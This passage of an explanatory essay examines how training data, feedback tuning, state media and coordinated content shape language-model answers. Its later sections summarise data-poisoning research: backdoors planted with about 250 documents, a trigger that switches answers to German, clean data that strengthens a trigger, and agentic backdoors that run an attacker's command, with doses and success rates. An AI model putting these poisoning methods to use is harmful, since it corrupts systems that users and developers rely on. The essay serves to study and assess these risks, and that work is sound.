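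If the result carries over to ordinary text, it suggests that coordinated propaganda will be hard to defend against. People who get a fact wrong independently tend to be wrong in different ways, whereas a coordinated campaign repeats the same story. I would not rely heavily on this result, though, because one person ran the experiments, mostly on artificial maths problems, and makes no claims about commercial models. The claim that vaccines are safe is also connected to a large body of text on immunology and epidemiology, and Krestnikov's corpora contain nothing comparable.

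*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how sources and repetition in retrieved text affect the answers of 13 models. Each model saw pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, buildings and events, with a source named for each table. The models generally favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But showing the same social media user's table twice reversed the preference for the government source and changed the answer probabilities by about 30 percentage points on average. When a single table named two social media users, which added a supporter without repeating the text, the change was only about 6 points.

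An instruction to ignore simple repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original ranking. These facts were all invented, so the models had no memorised answer to weigh against the repeated text, whereas they would have one for vaccines. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), false claims moved models much more when they came from a seemingly credible source than when the user merely believed them, and results from a lookup tool were particularly influential.

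### How feedback amplifies an existing majority

The usual way to turn raters' choices between answers into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians first used for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives each answer a reward $r$ and assumes that raters prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

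Under this formula, raters choose $A$ half the time when the rewards are equal, and about 73% of the time when $A$'s reward is higher by 1. The developer trains the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

Next, the developer tunes the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. Formally, tuning looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

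$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer and $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The KL term measures how far the new answer probabilities are from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance costs. The standard solution is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

In other words, tuning multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. (In practice $\pi_0$ is usually the pretrained model after some training on example answers. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which aims at the same solution without a separate reward model.)

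Take the 70% from the table above, and assume that the model gives the consensus answer 70% of the time and the contrary answer 30% of the time. If the consensus answer's reward is higher by 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the new odds are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times e^{1/0.5} \approx 2.33 \times 7.39 \approx 17.2,$$

which is a probability of about 94.5%. Neither the text nor the raters were anything like that lopsided. The consensus answer had 70% of the text and 73% of the raters' choices, and the tuned model gives it almost 95% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$ the figure would be 99.2%. Hausfather describes this stage as collapsing many plausible replies into one, and the formula shows why it can.

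The multiplication also limits what feedback can do. With the same rewards, an answer that starts at 1% reaches only about 7%, so raters can strengthen an answer the model already gives much more easily than they can establish a rare one.

The example also suggests how feedback could protect against flooding. Before tuning, an attacker would need to add 240 contrary pages to the existing 180 to match the 420 consensus pages and bring the model to an even split. After tuning, an even split would require 7.39 contrary pages for every consensus page, so the attacker would need to add about 2,900. This assumes that the model's probabilities follow page counts and that the rewards don't change. An attacker could also use organised votes to change the rewards. If the contrary answer had the higher reward by the same gap of 1, the probability of the consensus answer would fall from 70% to 24%.

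Real training usually stops short of the ideal solution, and it involves many possible answers rather than two. Tuning still amplifies any systematic preference in the same way, including a preference for answers that merely sound like a careful doctor's.

### Political content in the OLMo corpora

Most companies keep their training data secret, which makes it hard to check whether a chatbot's answers reflect its data. OLMo's training data is public. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares the political content at each stage of Olmo 3's training with the views the model expressed afterwards. The researchers drew random samples of up to 500,000 documents per stage, leaving out code, maths and non-English text, and used the full set of preference data.

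Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On a test set of human-labelled news articles, the pair correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the study may understate the left-leaning share.

Ceron and colleagues measured views on policy across eight issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. For each issue, they counted the documents that supported and opposed a position. They also asked the models to respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice tools, 2,160 times each across different phrasings. The last column below gives the correlation between the two sets of results.

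| Stage of Olmo 3's training | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Post-training data contained less political text than pretraining data, but that text leaned further left. The model's stances already leaned left before post-training, so the later stages seem to have strengthened the lean rather than created it. The formula for feedback would predict roughly this, although the study didn't test it. The correlation averaged 0.88 across the Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia model families. It was weakest for Pythia, at 0.66, and not statistically significant there because the model gave so many invalid answers.

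These correlations are limited evidence because each rests on only eight data points, one per policy issue. More importantly, the pretraining datasets of all three families are very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances. Olmo 3 would therefore probably correlate well with Falcon 2's training data, which it wasn't trained on. The results are consistent with the idea that models absorb the balance of opinion in their training text, but they can't show that Olmo 3 got its views from its own corpus in particular. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that changing the data would change the model. Showing this would require training otherwise identical models on different data mixtures.

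The study also concerns value questions more than facts, so it is only indirect evidence about consensus answers.

### The same question in different languages

Changing the language of a question is an easier way to vary which part of the training data influences the answer. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues asked nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, about 24 political issues, many of them international disputes. They established each model's stance with plain English questions, then tried to change it by adding an opposing argument, giving arguments for both sides, reversing the question's framing or translating the question into a language of the countries involved.

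Among the seven models that could answer translated questions, translation changed the most stances, with 30, slightly more than the 27 changed by opposing arguments. The two counts aren't fully comparable. Only 18 of the issues had translated versions, so translation had fewer opportunities to change a stance. But for disputes between countries with different languages, Alali and colleagues counted a change if either language produced one, so translation had two chances on each of those issues.

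GPT-4o mini supported Greece's claim in the dispute over the Aegean islands when asked in Greek, and Turkey's when asked in Turkish. On seven such disputes, answers reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. Alali and colleagues suggest that a Turkish prompt gives more influence to Turkish documents, which more often take Turkey's side. A model that learned how often each answer follows each kind of context would be expected to behave this way, but the explanation is an inference because they did not examine any training data. A model might also use the prompt's language to predict what the user wants to hear.

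Still, just over half of the 216 combinations of model and issue showed no change under any method. No model changed its answer that Palestinians are oppressed or that the blockade of Qatar was unjustified. Language probably matters most where texts in different languages disagree. The study included no questions with a scientific consensus, but I expect language to have a much smaller effect on those, because Greek and Turkish medical journals disagree about vaccines far less than Greek and Turkish newspapers disagree about the Aegean.

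### How well "consensus machine" fits

Hausfather's description fits a question like vaccines and autism well, because most reputable text gives the same answer, developers give such text extra weight, and feedback amplifies the result. It fits questions about the Aegean islands badly, because one model can give opposite answers depending on the language. In that case, it makes little sense to describe the model's consensus without saying who is asking and how.

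He also writes that training favours answers that are both common and consistent, but the evidence is much stronger for common answers than for consistent ones. In Krestnikov's experiments, a consistent falsehood generally did as well as the truth when the two were equally frequent, and better when the falsehood was more common. The tendency towards mainstream answers doesn't come from prediction alone, since GPT-3, which had little training beyond prediction, repeated many popular misconceptions.

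I think the phrase also understates how much the developer decides. Hausfather expects expert views to reach more people because models give them more weight, but models do so largely because developers chose to repeat Wikipedia in the training data, filter for educational text and reward careful answers. The same methods applied to a different selection of text would produce a different consensus. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's model, sided with the Chinese government on all five of Alali and colleagues' questions about China, while most of the other models opposed it on nearly all of them. The study can't show whether this came from DeepSeek's training text or from deliberate post-training.

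## Chinese state media in training data

DeepSeek has to follow Chinese regulations, which might explain why its model sides with the Chinese government. OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to, yet their models also describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably when users ask in Chinese than in English. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the training data. The Chinese state scripts some of what newspapers print and censors much of what it dislikes, and developers train their models on text scraped from the resulting web. The researchers treat this as a form of institutional influence, in which a powerful institution shapes the text available for training and so affects models it neither owns nor regulates.

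The paper appeared in *Nature* and contains six studies. Waight and colleagues accept that the results of each study have other possible explanations, and base their conclusion on all six together. They also believe that the influence has so far been unintentional. Some researchers think the Russian Pravda websites, by contrast, are a campaign aimed at chatbots.

### Official wording across the Chinese web

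The paper uses "state-coordinated media" for news that the state has scripted or selected, and avoids "propaganda" because people also use that word to attack media they oppose. One of its two collections holds 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that, according to earlier research by some of the same people, followed a central government script. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". The newspaper articles are coordinated inauthentic input in the strict sense, because both party and commercial papers ran government scripts as ordinary news, whereas the app's articles are openly official.

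Waight and colleagues searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. It contains about 189 million Chinese documents. They compared documents by the five-word sequences they share:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ count how often sequence $i$ occurs in each document. Two documents that each contain 100 different sequences and have 20 in common score 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored just above the threshold. One judged 85.6% of them to involve copying and the other 94.8%.

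About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. The researchers report that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia's website by about 41 to 1. That comparison is a little unfair because it identifies state media by shared wording but Wikipedia by web address. When the researchers matched Wikipedia by wording too, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

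Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. Most matched documents contain only passages of official wording, often on a page that combines several unrelated items, so a match doesn't show that the whole document is propaganda. Waight and colleagues think that direct scraping of newspapers explains some matches, but that standard official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet probably explain more.

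This makes the material hard to filter. A developer who removed every known Chinese government and news site would still keep about 88% of the matches. Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem either, because CulturaX had already been deduplicated.

### Phrases that commercial models can complete

CulturaX is only a rough guide to what OpenAI and Anthropic train on, because neither company publishes its training data. To find out whether the companies' models had seen official wording, the researchers picked about 1,000 twenty-word phrases characteristic of state-coordinated media, and about as many from the rest of CulturaX. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorised if fewer than about 40% of the characters would need changing to turn the continuation into the real ending.

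The models tested were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3. They had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, at least as high a share as for the other phrases.

Waight and colleagues found that official phrases were, if anything, harder to guess than others. They checked because official slogans could be easy to predict. For example, anyone used to party language could probably finish one memorised phrase, which goes from the "Four Consciousnesses" to the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds". In a sample of about 9.5 million Chinese documents, only 6.5% of the official ten-word openings always continued in the same way, compared with 44% of the others.

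This wording therefore probably appeared many times in the models' training data. The researchers deliberately chose repetitive phrases, so the test doesn't show that the models have memorised 3% to 10% of state media. A model can also complete a slogan without giving more favourable answers about the party that coined it.

### Further training on scripted news

Only one of the six studies changes a model's training data and measures what happens. It used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese text. The researchers gave separate copies continued pretraining on three sets of Chinese documents:

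- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- general web text from CulturaX, without the documents that resembled state-coordinated media.

Each copy then received the same short post-training, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with those of a Llama 2 without the extra pretraining. The win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4o judged the further-trained copy's answer more favourable to the Chinese government, so 50% would mean no difference.

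After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the win rate was almost 80%. Each example was at most 512 tokens, so together they had no more than about 3.3 million. All three sets of documents raised the win rate, but scripted news raised it most. The table summarises how the copies answered two of the questions after 64,000 examples.

| Further training | Is China an autocracy? | Are local elections fair and just? |
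|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| General web text | Yes, led by the Communist Party | Yes, with a multi-party system |
| Unscripted state news | No, a hybrid system | Yes, but with problems such as candidates needing government approval |
| Scripted state news | No, a democratic country | Yes, with strict oversight and severe punishment for misconduct |

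The first question comes close to having a consensus answer, since the standard classifications in political science count China as an autocracy. Llama 2's answer matched them before the extra training and contradicted them afterwards. The change appeared without a trigger, so it is a belief shift rather than a backdoor. Single answers are limited evidence, though, because on the second question the copy trained on general web text gave almost as flattering an answer as the copy trained on scripted news.

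The experiment can't show why scripted news had more effect than other state news. Scripted news may praise the government more, or repeat the same phrases more often. Krestnikov's maths experiments suggest that the repetition could matter, because a consistent falsehood had much more effect than scattered errors.

The training also changed answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and smaller in Korean. These languages share progressively fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese training documents. English answers also shifted, but less than Chinese ones.

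The figure of 6,400 documents applies to the Llama experiment and doesn't show how many it would take to shift ChatGPT. A referee, whose report *Nature* published with the paper, objected that commercial models are trained on government text mixed with neutral and critical writing, whereas this Llama's extra training used almost only government text. Waight and colleagues largely agree. They note that text used late in training probably influences a model more, and they present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism rather than a copy of commercial training. The effect also shrank when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so a commercial model's much longer post-training might reduce it further.

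Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions, so the result is probably not specific to Llama 2. However, the second experiment has the same weakness as the first. As with the OLMo correlations, settling the question for commercial models would require training otherwise identical models on different data, which is prohibitively expensive at that scale.

### The same question in Chinese and English

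If commercial models learned from state-coordinated media as Llama did, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The researchers put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages. Nine research assistants picked the more favourable answer in each pair. They saw both answers in the same language, one in translation, and didn't know which was which. On average, they chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, which is close to chance.

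When a language model judged answers to a similar set of questions, it rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The larger model from each company had the higher percentage. Several models' answers were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. This fits the explanation that the bias comes from Chinese state media in the training data, since state media also defends other authoritarian governments.

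The gap also appears with real users' questions. Waight and colleagues took 822 prompts that mention Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models they tested were again more favourable in Chinese. Such conversations make up only an estimated 1.7% of the Chinese-language ones in WildChat. About half of the political prompts asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, so some of the slant probably reaches people who never used the chatbot.

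These comparisons can't show how much of the gap comes from state media. People writing in Chinese may think better of China than people writing in English do, even when the state hasn't scripted what they write. The Llama experiment partly supports this explanation, because general Chinese web text also made answers more favourable. However, that text isn't independent of the state, since censors had already removed some of the criticism. The models' answers might also be shifting toward the user's likely views, as with the Aegean islands. The English answer isn't necessarily the accurate one, because English-language text has its own slant.

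Whatever its exact cause, the gap is smaller than the difference between developers. In a comparison covering both languages, DeepSeek-R1's answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions. A government that can regulate a developer probably has much more influence over its model than one that can only shape the training text.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The last of the six studies tests whether the pattern extends beyond China. It covers 37 countries, such as Hungary, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. A government that controls the media in one of these countries could affect most of the text in that language. The researchers asked four GPT and Claude models roughly 134 questions per country about its political system, institutions and leaders, in both the national language and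 English.

The national-language answer was more often the more favourable of the two for countries with less press freedom, as measured by the Reporters Without Borders index. For countries with the freest press, the two languages gave similar results, or the national-language answers were slightly less favourable.

This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the rest in other ways. Many are poorer and have less text online, and a model might give blander answers in languages it handles less well. The researchers partly addressed this by asking about the United States and China in the same languages. They generally didn't find the same relationship with press freedom, so these languages don't simply produce more favorable answers about every country. The result also held with other measures of media freedom, but it was much weaker for questions about individual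 leaders, especially with the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians. Only six of the countries fall into the index's worst category, and they are as different as India and Turkmenistan.

The main tests of commercial models ran between November 2023 and early 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. On their companion website, Waight and colleagues repeat the tests of memorised phrases, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the 37-country analysis with the newest models available at publication. The patterns therefore don't seem specific to the GPT-4o generation. The replication doesn't include the training experiment, so the causal evidence still comes from two small Llama models.

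Developers could close the gap between languages, for instance by translating every question into English before the model answers. Waight and colleagues say this would remove a symptom but not the underlying influence. That seems too pessimistic, because a model that always answered in English would presumably draw less on its Chinese training text, though that text includes good reporting and research as well as state media.

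### Three conditions for strong influence

Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution's influence will be strongest under three conditions:

1. It produces a critical mass of a particular kind of content.
2. It phrases its key ideas very consistently, which makes them easy for a model to pick up.
3. Its language is scarce in the training data, and most of the speakers live in one country.

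These conditions are a hypothesis, and the paper directly examines only part of the third, using childhood vaccine schedules. The schedules aren't propaganda but share some of its features. Health ministries have a near-monopoly on official schedules, repeat them in fixed wording and publish them in the national language. The researchers collected 1,128 dose recommendations from 59 countries. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, in each country's main language, how many months old a child should be when receiving each dose. The question didn't name a country, so the language was the only clue to which schedule applied.

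The models mostly gave the age recommended in the United States, which made up between 64.8% and 77.8% of all answers, depending on the model. This is partly because many other countries recommend the same age. But even where the local recommendation differed, the models gave the American age between 50.8% and 68.8% of the time.

For the 487 recommendations that differ from the American schedule, GPT-4o was more likely to give the local age when a language's speakers were more concentrated in one country. The estimated chance was 8% if 60% of the speakers live in the country and 16.8% if 98% do. Waight and colleagues say the results strongly suggest that institutions other than state media can influence models. The direction of the effect fits their theory, but its size is better evidence of the limits of a national institution's influence, since GPT-4o usually followed the American schedule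 even when almost all of a language's speakers lived in the health ministry's country.

Reassuringly, this suggests that a government publishing bad vaccine advice in its own language might struggle to change chatbots' health answers, because the models learned from a much larger body of English text. More worryingly, it also suggests that one country's health authorities can influence answers far beyond its borders. A change like the CDC's on hepatitis B could eventually affect the answers given to parents who ask in Croatian.

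### State media in 136 countries

China is a special case in several ways, but a newer dataset helps show where else the three conditions might hold. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, a family of open training datasets. Their definition of "state media" includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets.

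They found that controlled outlets' share of state media pages in English web crawls rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. But all state media together made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these figures shows that controlled outlets accounted for about 0.14% of all English pages in 2013 and still only about 0.18% in 2025. The sharp rise in their share of state media pages after 2024 came mostly from independent broadcasters blocking web crawlers, which cut those broadcasters' pages several-fold. The controlled category also includes Al Jazeera and, since a reclassification in 2025, Voice of America. Under the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

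State media's share is far higher in some smaller languages, at 17.8% of Uyghur pages in the dataset, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. A high share doesn't always mean government control, since the 7.7% for Norwegian Nynorsk comes entirely from independent outlets.

For Chinese, Li and colleagues found a share of 0.2%, against 1.64% in the *Nature* paper. The figures are compatible because Li and colleagues counted pages on state media's own websites, while the *Nature* paper counted shared wording wherever it appeared. If 12% of the 1.64% came from known government and news sites, those sites' share would also be about 0.2%. The datasets and lists of sites differ, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that counting only pages on state media's websites could miss most of the official wording in other languages too.

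State media can also influence a chatbot through retrieval. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to consult on territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language articles aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect.

### What this implies for English-language science

An English-language campaign against the consensus on vaccines or climate change could meet only one of the three conditions, consistent phrasing. English is the best-represented language in most training data and isn't concentrated in one country, and no institution produces more than a small part of the English text about vaccines. If these are the right conditions, a commercial model's English answers on these subjects should be much harder to change than its Chinese answers about the Communist Party.

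None of the six studies directly tests whether coordinated false input can change a chatbot's answer to a question with a scientific consensus. They mostly measure how favourable an answer is to a government, and many of their questions, such as whether someone is a good leader, have no consensus answer. The autocracy question does have one, but Llama 2 was trained on so little Chinese text that there was little to offset the scripted news.

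The condition about critical mass also applies to a subject rather than to a whole language. State-coordinated wording appears in under 2% of Chinese documents overall but in up to 24% of those that name particular leaders or institutions. To reach 24% on a subject that already has 1,000 pages, a campaign would need to add about 316 pages, and on a subject with a million pages, about 316,000. A campaign in English could therefore reach that share for an obscure medical treatment even if it could not for vaccines. The Chinese government can also delete pages that contradict it, which an outside campaign could not do.

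## The experiment with 250 poisoned documents

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute (a British research institute for AI and data science), Oxford and ETH Zurich reported their results in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that about 250 documents planted a backdoor in a language model whether the model had trained on 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. In these tests, the attacker didn't need more documents as the training data grew, whereas a campaign that needs a certain share of the text on a subject has to publish more as coverage of the subject grows. There are good reasons to think that the result doesn't apply to a chatbot's answers about vaccines, where it would be alarming.

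### 72 models and three doses

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a fixed computing budget, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

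The poisoned documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing each token from 20 equally likely ones. Gibberish has very high perplexity because its tokens are hard to predict. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

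The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, when the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. The effect was weaker in the smallest model than in the other three, but with 500 documents the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart. Charts published by Anthropic show that the backdoor typically appeared after a model had been trained on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, however much clean text came between them.

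The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had required a fixed share of the training data, attackers would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, compared with 250 for the smallest. Most earlier work had assumed a roughly fixed share, which implied that attacks would become less practical as training sets grew.

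The main comparison increases model size and training data together. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. The runs with half and twice the usual data avoid this problem but cover only a fourfold range, which is a limitation because commercial developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

The researchers also ran a wider test using fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned ones to make the trigger work more than 80% of the time. The researchers fitted a formula to these results in which the number needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the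 dataset's size, so it barely rises as the dataset gets larger.

### What further clean training did

The researchers also planted the German trigger in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and then continued its pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of clean training weakened the backdoor by about the same amount. The speed depended on how they had spread the poisoned examples, but they tried too few arrangements to find a pattern.

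Training against the specific behaviour worked much better. The researchers used German answers as a stand-in for misbehaviour and trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the trigger's success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero.

This test was easier for the developer than it would be in practice, because a real developer wouldn't know what the hidden behaviour was. But on a settled factual question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, the developer knows which answer is wrong and can test for it and train against it. A propagandist trying to change that answer therefore can't keep the intended behaviour secret, as someone planting a backdoor can.

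### Why clean text doesn't dilute a trigger

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequency with which a continuation $y$ follows a context $c$ in the training data, $n(c,y)/n(c)$, and the trigger is part of $c$. If the trigger occurs in 250 documents and gibberish follows it every time, the frequency is 250/250, and a trillion more tokens of clean text without the trigger would not change either count. Accurate text about vaccines, however, lowers the frequency of a false claim about them, because it adds to $n(c)$ but not to $n(c,y)$.

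This explains why the amount of clean text matters so little, but not why 100 documents were too few, since by the formula a single document would be enough. In practice, a model learns in small steps and seems to need a minimum number of examples before it picks up the association.

Clean data can even strengthen a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on these lists, which contained no German. A model can pick up traits from another copy's output even when the text seems unrelated to them, but the second copy never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, it answered in German on 72% of prompts that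 mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the model's tendency to use German is

$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2,$$

where $x_1 = 1$ if the prompt asks for numbers and $x_2 = 1$ if it mentions Michael. In every poisoned example both are 1 and the target is $s = 1$, so the data only require that $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. The model can't tell whether the task or the name is responsible. The clean examples have $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and a target of 0. They force $w_1$ to 0 and therefore $w_2$ to 1, which is a backdoor.

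Removing the name takes away this escape. With $k$ poisoned and $n$ clean examples that all look alike, the regression has only one weight to fit, and the best fit is the average of the targets,

$$w_1 = \frac{k}{k+n},$$

which is simply the poisoned share. Consistent with this, the German effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues took the name out of the poisoned examples. Their language experiments used only fine-tuning, on models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, and they too found that the attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

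Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted pretraining text without a trigger worsens a model's predictions of clean text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity is approximately $C\varepsilon^{a}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and how long it has trained. This is consistent with the view that share matters when there is no trigger, but the results can't separate the effect of share from that of the number of poisoned tokens, because the total amount of text was the same within each comparison and the two rose together. They also measured general text quality rather than belief in any particular claim.

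### A toy calculation for a settled question

Suppose that $a$ documents in the training data support the consensus, $b$ oppose it, and an attacker adds $d$ more that oppose it. The contrary share becomes

$$\frac{b+d}{a+b+d},$$

and an even split requires $d = a - b$. The table compares a heavily documented question with an obscure one.

| Question | Supporting documents | Opposing documents | Contrary share before | Contrary share after 250 more | Added documents needed for an even split |
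|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.99% | 1.23% | 99,000 |
| Obscure | 10 | 0 | 0% | 96% | 10 |

The same 250 documents barely change the answer to the first, settled question but largely determine the answer to the second, obscure one. Feedback widens this gap. If it multiplies the odds of the consensus answer by 7.39, as in the earlier example, it would take about 738,000 added documents to make the planted claim as likely as the consensus answer on the settled question. On the obscure question, the planted claim would still have a probability of about 77% after 250 documents.

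In these figures, every document has equal weight and all the planted ones get past the developer's filters. In real training, the supporting documents could count for more if encyclopedia pages are repeated, while planted pages that imitate a newspaper could gain some extra weight. The calculation also leaves out the effect of repetition among the planted documents, although 250 reworded versions of one story might have more influence than 250 unrelated errors.

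The toy model also has no minimum number of planted documents. It predicts that 100 planted documents against 10 reliable ones would give the false claim a 91% share, yet in the experiment 100 documents failed to establish a trigger even with no competing text. The minimum could be lower for a false claim, since a sentence may be easier to learn than gibberish, but the experiment doesn't show this.

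### What the result does not show about ordinary answers

Readers can easily overgeneralize the study and conclude that 250 documents can change what a model says about anything. The Oxford group's notice for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume" and leaves out the study's limits. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, presents the finding as a general rule that the number of poisoned samples matters, rather than their share of the training data.

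The poisoned models still behaved normally without the trigger, and the study was not designed to change ordinary answers. On seven standard tests, including science questions, a version of Pythia with the German backdoor scored within one percentage point of the clean model. Someone who asked a poisoned model about vaccines without typing the trigger would presumably get the same answer as before. Experiments such as *Layer of Truth* (2025) train models on false statements and then test whether their answers to ordinary questions change.

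Anthropic's claims were narrower than the headline. It described the result as applying to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and said it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. It also pointed out that an attacker's main obstacle is getting any poisoned page into the training data, rather than producing enough of them. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make that page longer.

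### A more complex behaviour

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor closer to a serious attack. It was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if it worked at least once.

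With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate after post-training was 0.0% at all three sizes. These documents averaged only about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish study, so 250 of them contained much less poisoned text. But 2,500 of them contained slightly more than the gibberish study's 250, and the success rate was still at most 1.4%.

Far larger doses did work. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, or roughly 500,000 documents, the more effective of two triggers succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. All three had trained on the same amount of text, so the larger models were more vulnerable to the same dose. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they tested no model larger than 4 billion parameters.

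These results limit the 250-document finding, but they don't settle whether complex behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data. In single runs with 50,000 documents and the weaker trigger, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The training sets differed in size, but neither explanation would predict that pattern, and much of it may be noise. Hu and colleagues also tested a more complex behaviour than the gibberish study did and, unlike that study, put their models through full post-training. Either difference could explain why 250 documents were no longer enough.

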